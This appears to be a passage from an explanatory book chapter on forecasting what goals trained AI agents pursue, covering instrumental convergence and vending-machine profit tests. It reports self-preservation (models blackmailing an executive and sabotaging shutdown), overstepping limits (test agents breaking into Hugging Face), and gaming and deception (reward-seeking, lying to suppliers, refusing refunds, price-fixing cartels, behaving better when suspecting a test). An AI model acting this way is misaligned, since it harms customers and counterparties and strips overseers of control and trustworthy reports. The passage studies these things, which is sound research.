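Someone could still argue that the CoinRun agent wanted the coin but believed that coins are always at the right-hand end. Since it ran past a coin in plain view, it would also have to believe that the object it passed was not the real coin. This explanation is hard to refute from a few games, but it predicts different behavior in an agent that can learn from its mistakes. If such an agent wanted the coin and had a false belief about it, it should start picking up coins once it finds nothing at the end.

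### A goal from another agent

The CoinRun agent and KataGo each got their goals from training on a single game. Language-model agents can also take on goals from what they read, including messages from other agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that the hack lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on a shared message board that nobody had authorised.

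OpenAI had been running the tests to measure its models' hacking abilities, with some safeguards switched off, and had meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet. It describes what the agents did as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test problems. Levine emphasises that the goal of hacking the site, which hundreds of agents adopted, came from another AI agent and not from any human.

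Both accounts can be true. One agent might have seen the break-in as a way to solve its test problem, and others might then have taken it up as a task in its own right. A forecaster who knew only that OpenAI wanted to measure its models safely would not have predicted a break-in, but one who assumed the agents would do whatever solved the test problems might have expected them to try to get round the restrictions. To predict that hundreds of agents would work on one agent's project, the forecaster would also have needed to know how they respond to requests from other agents.

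The incident also shows the value of examining agents' reasoning. According to Levine, the investigators relied on transcripts in which the agents reasoned about how to carry out the hack. With only records of the agents' actions, the investigators might have struggled to tell whether each agent chose the target itself or got it from another.

### Goals that training might produce

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project has tried to list the goals that training might give a powerful AI. Its example is Agent-3, an imaginary AI from its scenario *AI 2027* that can do the work of a human research engineer. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, estimated how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. Their estimates can add up to more than 100 per cent because several goals can feature at once.

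The last column of the table below adds an invented case. Agent-3 finds that an automatic test accepts a faulty program. Its written rules require it to report all faults to a mailing list, but the people who wrote them didn't realise that the list is public and that a report would help hackers.

| Goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland | What Agent-3 might do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The written rules | 25% | 5% | 40% | Report the fault to the public list |
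| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% | Tell the developers privately |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% | Send a vague note and count it as a report |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% | Submit the faulty program if it will earn a high score |
| Something that went along with reward in training | 50% | 80% | 50% | Submit it to get more passed tests, even if nobody is scoring |
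| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% | Impossible to say without knowing the goal |

Kokotajlo gives arguments for and against each possible goal. An AI might learn to follow its written rules because they feature heavily in training, but training may reward it for seeming honest instead of being honest. An AI that understands what its developers meant might follow their intentions when the rules fail, but the developer's hundreds of employees have different intentions, and the rules are closer to what training scores. Pressure to finish tasks could also push an AI towards a convenient reading of "always be honest" that permits true but misleading statements.

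The case for reward as the goal resembles Cotra's argument about the training game. One of Kokotajlo's objections is that developers could catch a reward-seeker by offering it rewards for plainly breaking the rules. A goal that was only correlated with reward could be harder to spot. If Agent-3 had trained on thousands of computer games, it might have learned to pursue higher scores, and a score counter in its workplace chat could then distract it from its job.

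The last row includes goals that an AI might reach by reasoning about morality or absorb from stories about AI. Kokotajlo mentions a preliminary experiment in which models trained on documents about AI systems cheating to get reward became more likely to do the same.

The forecasters disagree most about reward. Kokotajlo's probability that reward will be a prominent goal is ten times Larsen's, so they should also disagree sharply about any forecast that assumes the AI seeks reward, such as a forecast that it will take control of its own scoring. These percentages don't convert directly into forecasts of behaviour, because an AI with several prominent goals could combine them in different ways.

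An AI system with several goals might weigh them against one another, or pursue one goal in some circumstances and another in the rest. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the chance that such switching would feature prominently at 80 per cent, and Larsen at 90. Kokotajlo's example is a company that maximises profit but would turn to disaster relief if a disaster struck in front of it and people were begging for help. A company that weighed profit against relief would give some money to distant disasters or prepare for one nearby, and an observer could notice this in its accounts. The company that switches does neither, so years of its records would fit profit maximisation, and an observer could not learn from them what it would do in a flood.

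Kokotajlo also thinks some AIs may have stable goals only within a normal range of situations. Outside that range, they might extend their goals in ways that depend on chance details of wording or recent experience, or abandon them. He expects such a system could still be very good at whatever it ended up doing.

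## Forecasting from aims that most goals share

Forecasters disagree widely about which goals training will produce, so a forecast that holds for any goal would be very useful. Similarly, an economist who doesn't know whether a firm sells shoes or software can still predict that it will accept a free way to cut its costs, because lower costs mean more profit from either product.

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would all try to protect themselves and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in 2012, as the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that certain aims would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed surviving, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent,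 improving technology, and acquiring resources. Survival is on the list because a robot can't fetch coffee, make paperclips, or count grains of sand after someone has switched it off. Later writers often group these aims under the term "power".

The economist who forecasts cost-cutting doesn't know the firm's product but does know its aim, and the forecast depends on that aim. The revenue-maximising firm in the earlier pricing example earns the same revenue whatever its costs are, so it has no reason to cut them unless its shareholders' minimum profit is at risk. Omohundro and Bostrom were trying to forecast without knowing the aim.

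Bostrom also infers what an agent will do from what would help it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that being a billionaire would help with many of Gallow's own ends, but trying to become one would take more time than the money is worth. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually have several goals at once. Money from a bank robbery would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but the robbery would conflict with others. Agents also differ in how far they go to get money or power. Most people seek some money, few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. A forecast of catastrophe depends on AI systems going as far as trying to take over the world.

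### Counting goals on a decision tree

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They considered an agent that moves between a limited number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. A policy is optimal if no other policy would receive more reward.

Suppose someone is about to switch an agent off. The agent can allow this and remain in the state Off for ever, or it can stay on and then settle permanently in state A or state B. It cares about its average reward over unlimited time, so only the state it settles in matters. If the three states are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order, there are six possible goals:

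| Reward in Off | Reward in A | Reward in B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Allow shutdown |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Allow shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on, go to A |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on, go to A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on, go to B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on, go to B |

Staying on is best for four of the six goals, although none of them mentions survival. If staying on led to 99 final states instead of two, it would be best for 99 per cent of goals. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, where a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of outcomes, while a player who dies can reach only one.

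"Most" has a precise meaning in the theorem. Take any reward function *R* and list every function that results from rearranging its rewards among the states. Staying on is better for most reward functions if, whichever *R* one starts from,

number of rearrangements that favour staying on ≥ number that favour shutdown

The count therefore covers rearrangements of rewards and weights them equally. It doesn't cover the goals developers try to give their systems or the goals training tends to produce. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

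They also define an agent's power in a state *s* as its average ability to earn future reward:

power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *γ* is how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now, and *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can earn starting from *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, because the agent can't affect it. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 1/2 in Off, which is the average of one random number, and 2/3 once it has chosen to stay on, which is the average of the higher of two.

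An action that gives the agent more power in this sense isn't always the best one. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, such an action is optimal for only a third of these random reward functions, because for the others it is a detour.

The theorem concerns optimal policies, but real agents don't know all their options. Turner and colleagues imagine a fork where one side leads to three final states and the other to two. The first side has an astronomical number of actions, and all but two of them lead to the same final state. An optimal agent has more power on that side, but a real agent would almost never find the two actions that lead elsewhere, so it would have more choice in practice on the other side. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the comparison of power to agents that fall slightly short of optimal, but this applies to a trained system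 only if it comes that close.

Turner and colleagues warn that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power, and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also take the reward function to be the agent's goal in their theorem, but Turner later argued that training an agent with reward doesn't necessarily make it want reward.

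### Counting sheep

Thorstad disputes this way of counting goals. Suppose the developers replace Off with Dreamland, a place the agent can never leave. It contains many states that the agent can move between, and in each the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states where the agent could settle, and an agent that stays out can reach only A and B, then by the same reasoning Dreamland is best for ten-twelfths of goals.

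A defender of the theorem who accepts this result must also accept that developers could make most agents harmless by offering them enough ways to count sheep. The defender could instead answer that a sensible agent would regard all the Dreamland states as much the same. Thorstad sympathises with that answer, but if it is right, counting the states on each side does little to help us predict what an agent will choose until we know which differences between states the agent cares about.

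Thorstad also doubts that an agent could easily have had the rearranged goals. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if the two values were swapped. If we add blackmail and murder to the person's options, most rearrangements favour a crime, but the person is no more likely to commit one. Similarly, if developers train a system to accept shutdown, the fact that many goals favour resisting shutdown doesn't show that the training will probably fail.

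This is a strong objection to using the count as a probability, but Thorstad's reasons for expecting training to succeed are weaker. One is that language models understand morality well. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours for use in experiments. But GPT-4o was answering about an imaginary case, and Zhou and Ackerman found that models' stated preferences had little effect on how hard they worked.

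### What random desires imply

Gallow grants Bostrom the assumptions that a superintelligent agent called Sia has desires and that we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. Gallow then asks which choices this makes likely. If two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each one. For example, if Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources or improve her own mind would delay the milk.

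Gallow calls an option convergent if Sia is more likely to choose it than she would be by picking at random. In this sense, Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping her desires as they are, and making choices that give her more choices later. The first bias arises partly because a coin toss between two outcomes can never be better for her than both of them. Gallow finds no bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence as such. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the second bias, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

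This claim and the finding of Turner and colleagues can both be right, as the decision tree shows. The tree contains three complete plans: allow shutdown, stay on and go to A, or stay on and go to B. Each plan is best for two of the six goals, so staying on is best for four of them only because two of the plans begin that way. This count gives no reason to expect an AI to seize a particular data centre, because plans that involve doing so are only one kind among the many that begin with staying on.

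Gallow's result depends on treating Sia's desires for different possible worlds as unrelated, so that knowing how much she wants one world doesn't help us predict how much she wants another. Most goals that people can describe aren't like that. An agent that wants paperclips will value similar worlds similarly, and will generally prefer a world with more paperclips to one with fewer. Steel and electricity would help it, as they would help agents that want cars or bridges. This is a good reason to expect more convergence than Gallow finds. But anyone who relies on it is assuming something about the goal, and has to explain why AI systems will want things that take a lot of steel.

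### Extreme resources compared with what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions the premise that acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal. On the account Sharadin favours, an action promotes a goal only relative to another action, by making success more likely than that action would.

An AI with almost any goal would do better with extreme resources than with none, but it will rarely face that choice. Similarly, whatever a man named Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by eating people than by eating poison, but this is no reason to fear him, because he will almost never have to choose between the two. The comparison that matters for safety is between extreme resources and moderate ones, and for many goals extreme resources are no better. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar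 as with a million.

A defender might answer that an agent can nearly always make success slightly more certain. A maximiser with a million dollars could keep a spare stick of gum, or hire someone to guard the shop. If the goal has a deadline, such precautions may take too much time to be worthwhile. If it has none, the answer is somewhat persuasive, but only for a system that would act to raise its chance of success by one in a billion and has no better option. The disagreement then depends on how closely the system resembles a maximiser.

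Bostrom's examples are mostly open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, for which more computers would always help. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most of the goals an AI might have are open-ended. Even when having vast resources would help with a goal, trying to get them may not, because the attempt is harder than a modest one and can fail more disastrously. Still, forecasters don't need most possible goals to be open-ended, because developers choose which goals to train for, and "earn as much as you can" is an obvious thing for a business to ask of an agent.

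### When one position gives more power than another

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of the thesis. It assumes an expected-utility maximiser with randomly generated goals and measures the agent's power by how widely it can vary the probabilities of different outcomes. If one position lets the agent do everything that another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the first position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and may accept some risk to get there. Survival fits this description fairly well, because an agent that survives can usually produce the same results as its own destruction by doing nothing.

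Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that, for such choices, no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what an agent with unknown goals will probably choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position 1, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In position 2, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving the other three at one-sixth each.

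An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the rest does better in position 1, where it can always avoid that outcome, than in position 2, where it can avoid it only five times in six. An agent that wants one outcome and cares about nothing else does better in position 2, because it succeeds there half the time, compared with a third of the time in position 1. To predict which position an agent will choose, a forecaster needs to know which kind of agent is more common.

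The gaps in the ranking matter less when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every goal would favour that over a position with little influence. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence will be informative if future systems have such a chance, but may be relatively uninformative if they live among many powerful rivals, as people and states do. Even an agent with such a chance might not take it if its prospects were already good or the attempt required large sacrifices. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly note that nation-states seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

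An agent can also gain power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, every one of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, reach a similar conclusion by separating two meanings of power. One is the ability to reach one's goal even if circumstances change, which a chess player gains by controlling the centre of the board. The other is control over things that people need. They think an AI with distant goals will predictably seek the first kind, but that its pursuit of the second is much harder to predict. A mathematician would cross the street for $10 million, but she might not give up years of mathematics to earn it. An AI that wanted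 100,000 followers on Twitter could become famous, pay people, write cutting jokes or take over the world, and its choice would depend on its abilities. As with the chess engine, a forecaster may be able to predict that the AI will succeed without predicting how. Levinstein and Rushing still put the chance that an advanced AI will seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25 per cent.

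### Models that face replacement or shutdown

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models resist replacement or shutdown when they have a task to finish. In June 2025, Anthropic published a study of what it calls agentic misalignment. Its researchers placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, gave them harmless business goals and let them read and send email. In one scenario, the company's plans conflicted with the model's goal, and an executive intended to replace the model. The model also came across a personal secret it could use against him.

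Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to succeed, so these rates don't show how often a model would do this in an ordinary office. Instructions not to endanger people or exploit their private affairs greatly reduced harmful behaviour but didn't eliminate it. Anthropic's report, which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) quotes, attributes the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion. The report adds that Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

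Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tried a simpler task. Models worked on short mathematics problems and learned partway through that the computer would shut down before they could finish. In results from May 2025, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite being instructed to allow it, and far more often without that instruction. Palisade's larger study that September, which included GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found interference in up to 97 per cent of runs in some conditions. Clearer and more emphatic instructions generally reduced interference.

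These results partly fit instrumental convergence, which predicts that a model will resist being shut down because it can't finish its task once it stops running. In Anthropic's study, harmful behaviour almost disappeared when the model faced neither replacement nor a conflict over its goal, as the theory would suggest. But some models still resorted to blackmail when they read that their replacement would pursue the same goal. An agent that cared only about the goal would have had no reason to resist, unless it doubted what it had read.

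Confusion about instructions explains part of Palisade's results. A model that is told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown has to guess which matters more. In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told Gemini 2.5 Pro explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing, and it stopped interfering, as one would expect of a model trying to follow its instructions. Confusion less easily explains why Palisade's models obeyed the instruction to allow the shutdown less often when it appeared in the system prompt, the part of a model's instructions that developers usually train it to give the most weight.

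A model might also be continuing a familiar kind of story. Its training text includes many stories about machines that fight to survive, and an executive with a secret who is about to replace an AI would fit easily into one. Palisade found that models interfered more when the prompt included a warning that they would never run again. An interest in the task can't easily explain the difference, since the warning doesn't affect whether the mathematics gets done, but a model playing a character who fears death would respond to it.

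Models' suspicions about being tested complicate all three explanations. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was in a test. This could mean that the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. Or whatever led it to notice the artificial set-up may also have made it less inclined to go along with the plot. The researchers didn't control what the model believed, so the comparison can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

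A better experiment would vary the cause that each explanation relies on. In separate runs, researchers could tell the model that another system will finish the task after the shutdown, state which instruction takes priority, and remove the dramatic details. If interference fell only in the first case, that would be good evidence that the model was pursuing the task. The existing results suggest that the importance of each explanation varies with the set-up, and the rates describe models from 2025 that developers have since replaced. The results do show that a model can resist shutdown without having a long-term plan for power.

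Such behaviour has also occurred outside simulated offices. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test, they gained access to real computers, which is closer to Omohundro's prediction that AI systems would try to acquire resources.

### Whether models are too complicated for the argument

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a 2026 essay that people who predict that AI will inevitably destroy humanity have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for proof. In his years of building AI systems, he had often seen neat stories about them turn out to be wrong, particularly stories about how behaviour learned in training will carry over to new situations. He objected most to the hidden assumption that a model pursues a single, narrow goal and treats everything else as a means to it. He wrote that Anthropic's researchers had found models to be far more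 psychologically complex, and cited their work on introspection and on personas, the characters that models learn to produce. He still took the danger seriously, and described what he considered a more moderate and robust account of how models might come to seek power.

Critics replied online that instrumental convergence describes real patterns in markets, biology, computer security and many other kinds of conflict. They argued that present models depart from these patterns because they aren't yet very powerful, so the models' complexity is weak evidence about more powerful systems. They also argued that an AI that didn't seek power in some form would be too weak to do what people want from it. Even if one developer built a powerful system without this tendency, another could build a stronger one with it.

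Amodei's defenders answered with the example of a programming agent. The agent might understand that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing some software, and still write the software, because training had shaped it to write code rather than to maximise the probability that the code exists.

The patterns in markets and biology are real, but they support a narrower claim than the critics make. In both cases, selection favoured survival or growth directly. Animals avoid death because those that didn't left fewer descendants, not because each of them started with an arbitrary goal and worked out that survival would serve it. In Nelson and Winter's model, the fastest-growing firms come to dominate. Selection could act on AI systems in the same way if those that gained money or computing power could use it to run more copies of themselves. But where developers decide which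 systems to copy, they may discard one because it tried to seize power.

The critics have a better argument about difficulty. A system that can carry out a year-long project has to overcome obstacles nobody foresaw, and habits learned in training may not be enough. If it searches widely for ways around those obstacles, it will find some that involve gaining money, access or influence. Whether it uses them depends on how strongly it also cares about rules and other people, and Amodei's point about complexity applies here. The critics suggest looking for evidence in settings with fierce competition, large differences between success and failure, and few limits on time or resources. Researchers can build one such setting by having an AI agent run a business for profit.

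## A worked test with AI agents told to maximise profit

Andon Labs, an AI safety company, has built a test in which a language-model agent runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. The agent starts with $500, finds wholesalers online, orders stock by email, sets prices, answers customers' complaints and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. Its instructions, reproduced in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, are to maximise profit, with a warning that it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance" when the year ends. A forecaster therefore knows the stated goal, the deadline and most of the available actions, which is far more than anyone knows about the goals of future systems.

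### What a profit-maximiser would do

We can predict what a maximiser would do from the rules alone. It would add a larger margin to products whose buyers care less about price, and would change its prices as the weather and season changed demand. It would order enough at a time to get wholesale prices, and keep a second supplier in reserve, because suppliers in the simulation sometimes deliver late or go out of business. It would bargain hard, and would invent a quote from a rival supplier if it expected the lie to lower the price and go undetected.

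An agent that aimed only to maximise profit would refund a customer only if refusing would cost it more later. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, season, weather and price as factors that affect sales, but not how the agent has treated customers in the past. An agent that knew its treatment of customers didn't affect sales would refuse almost every refund. An agent that expected disappointed customers to stay away might pay some, so the forecast depends on the agent's beliefs as well as its goal.

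In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another, but Andon Labs scores each on its own balance. Suppose two agents each earn $40 a day at an agreed price, and would each earn $10 if they competed. An agent that undercuts the other earns $76 that day, but the agreement then collapses. A maximiser that trusts its rival should keep the agreement until the last day and then break it. If it expects the rival to do the same, it should break the agreement a day earlier, and repeating this reasoning leads it to break the agreement on the first day. An agent that expects nobody to notice its price cuts has no reason to wait. Knowing that both agents want profit is therefore not enough to predict whether they will form a cartel or how long it will last.

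The sharpest prediction is about the end of the year. Unsold stock adds nothing to a bank balance, so a maximiser would stop ordering in time, cut its prices to clear the machine and collect the cash from it. In the earlier pricing example, the best price was (100 + *c*)/2, or 60 when a unit cost 20. On the last day the agent has already paid for its stock and can't sell it tomorrow, so *c* is effectively zero and the best price falls to 50. *AutoVend* (2026), a similar test with 20 machines and 180 days, counts unexpired stock at cost in the final score. An unsold unit is therefore still worth 20, and the best price stays at 60. An agent that treated its last week the same way in both tests would be following a habit rather than maximising what it was told to.

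### Agents that gave money away

The first agents were too unreliable for most of these predictions to matter. In the original Vending-Bench of 2025, according to The Decoder, every model had runs that went badly wrong. A model would misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, and sometimes it got stuck in a loop of irrelevant activity and rarely recovered. Often it treated goods as delivered when they hadn't arrived. These were failures of ability, since knowing what was in stock would have helped an agent pursue almost any goal.

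An AI agent running a real shop failed in a different way. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, with instructions to generate profits. When a customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Customers also talked it into discounts, including one for Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it said it would stop, but it was offering discounts again within days.

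Missing the $100 offer looks like poor judgement, but the discounts are harder to explain as poor judgement alone. A merely incompetent shopkeeper should overcharge about as often as it undercharges, but this one's mistakes tended to favour whoever was talking to it. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes the same tendency in agents that ran seven vending machines for real customers. The agents handled small tasks well but planned poorly, and they regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit. One offered customers credits at its Happy Hour price, in effect borrowing from them on terrible terms. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help. An economist who assumed profit maximisation would have got the direction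 of these errors wrong, because the agents' habits led them to act against the goal in their instructions.

### A quarter of the estimated best

Later models have earned much more. In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* listed GPT-6 Astra first, with an average final balance of $15,515, and GPT-6 Sol second, with $14,428. xAI's Grok 4.3 had averaged only $35, while its Grok 4.7 reached $10,537. This improvement, like that of the football coaches who began using better statistics, suggests that much of the earlier shortfall came from mistakes.

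Even the best agent fell far short of maximum profit. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. GPT-6 Astra finished with about a quarter of that. The $63,000 was calculated, not earned by a person playing the game, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Retail prices alone probably can't explain a gap this large. In the earlier pricing example, a firm would have to charge about 25 or 95 instead of 60 to lose three-quarters of its profit. Andon Labs observes that the most successful models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year and found good purchase prices by bargaining persistently or changing suppliers. Weaker models presumably lose much of their profit before they set retail prices.

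Agents have also competed on profit outside simulations. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models invent businesses and try to sell to real customers. On 5 December 2026 all 15 listed businesses were losing money, and together they had made only 12 sales. Losses ranged from $18 to $503, and the business with the smallest loss had sold nothing. New businesses often lose money at first, so these results are weak evidence about how the businesses will end up.

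### Invented quotes and refused refunds

The agents' dealings with suppliers and customers fit profit maximisation better. In April 2026 Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School reported a study with Andon Labs in which 20 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek v3.2 and GPT-5.1, ran vending businesses for a simulated year. In some experiments an agent worked alone, and in others four agents shared a market and could email one another. Soltes and Jung told the agents to maximise profit and neither encouraged nor prohibited unethical conduct.

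Harvard's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes a "broad pattern" of misconduct by AI agents. Agents refused refunds by passing off defects as normal variation or by inventing company policies, and some fixed prices with competitors. Soltes said the agents did this deliberately to raise profit. The article gives no figures for how often each kind of misconduct occurred, so it doesn't show that agents usually behaved this way.

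Soltes and Jung also charged agents for the text they generated, so reasoning reduced their profit. Agents that had been weighing refund requests carefully began to dismiss most of them, often without reading them properly. Soltes compares this to the short-sighted and biased behaviour of people under similar constraints, but a profit-maximiser would do the same if ignored customers kept buying. Suppose a refund costs $3 and considering a request costs 10 cents. If refusing loses no later sales, a profit-maximiser will never grant the refund, so considering the request wastes 10 cents. Calling the shortcut a bias requires showing that it lost the agents money.

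Andon Labs has studied lies to suppliers in more detail. Because models often misremember prices, it counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Claude Opus 5.5 once told a supplier that it was paying a competitor $1.00 per soda. It had actually paid $1.35, and the competitor had refused its request for $1.00. The supplier matched the false price, which saved Opus 35 cents a can. In another run, Opus multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's prices.

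Not every model did this, and the most successful one did not lie at all:

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not been charged for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
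| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments as a written policy, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected price-fixing about 30 times |

The balances come from solo runs, so price-fixing can't explain them. They also don't show whether lying increases profit, because the models differ in skill too. Astra might have earned more if it had lied, or it might have lost good suppliers. Researchers could test this by running the same model with and without an instruction to quote only true prices and comparing what it paid.

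Conduct has also changed between model versions given the same goal. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 behaved deceptively, Opus 4.8 improved, and Claude Fable 5 moved back towards the earlier models. Andon Labs suggests that training rewards some bad behaviour, and that models find ways to justify it because they seem reluctant to think of themselves as bad. A forecaster who knew only that each model was supposed to maximise profit could not have predicted which ones would lie.

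### Cartels that collapsed and cartels that agents refused

In one of Soltes and Jung's shared markets, three agents formed a cartel and named it the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one agent discovered that another was selling below the agreed price and called this a "declaration of war". Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it in an arena game against Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) adds that Opus 5 also broke agreements with rivals.

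Economists would recognise this cheating, since members of a cartel always have a reason to cheat if they can avoid being caught. But the agents cheated early, whereas a maximiser that valued the agreement would have kept to it for most of the year. They may have expected their rivals to cheat first, or to not notice the cheating. They may also have given little thought to how their rivals would respond.

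Some agents refuse to collude even when it would help them win. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), researchers offered competing agents tools for secretly communicating or getting hints. GPT-4.1 consistently accepted and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently refused. Claude mentioned fairness or integrity in all 40 of the explanations collected from it, and in 11 it said it would rather lose than use the tool. These explanations may not reflect what caused the refusals, but we wouldn't expect an agent that cared only about winning to refuse.

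Instructions can weaken an AI agent's scruples. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a simulated market in which each agent's only stated aim was to maximise its total profit, and the prompt described the agent as just a trading algorithm. Nobody told the agents to collude, but models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to agree on minimum prices.

Agents can also reach high prices without talking. In 2024 the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 agents repeatedly set prices for competing products. Each agent could see past prices but could not send messages, and its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. Prices settled above the competitive level, partly, it seems, because the agents were avoiding a price war. Apparently harmless changes to the instructions affected how far above that level prices settled. Anto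 and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, ran a similar experiment with three newer models under supervision. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the competitive level however the supervisor intervened, but Claude Sonnet 4's prices fell to that level when the supervisor had a veto.

An agreement to keep prices high can survive among profit-maximisers only if each expects the others to punish a price cut. A good test for a cartel is therefore to cut one agent's price and watch how the others respond, since high prices alone don't prove collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) applies this test to language-model traders. The traders' written reasoning showed no cooperation or punishment. However, some small models that the researchers trained against scripted rivals learned to respond to price cuts, which could sustain collusion between copies of the same model. The researchers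 warn that their results don't rule out collusion by language-model agents.

Simpler pricing algorithms sometimes reach high prices by mistake. An algorithm that learns by trial and error may try an aggressive strategy, do badly through bad luck, and never try it again. If its competitors learn the same lesson, they all compete less aggressively and earn more than they would if they understood the market better. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses several studies of this effect. One suggests that prices move back towards the competitive level when algorithms are forced to explore more. A forecaster who took the high profits as evidence of skilful maximising would expect better algorithms to keep prices high, but better algorithms might compete harder and bring prices down.

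### Where economists' models fit AI agents

Hadfield and Koh, both economists, ask more generally how well their discipline's models describe AI agents. Developers build agents to achieve an objective given the available actions and information, and economists describe decision-makers in the same way. In experiments, language models had also made choices consistent with expected utility. These similarities may not be enough to justify putting "AI agent" where economic models refer to a person or firm.

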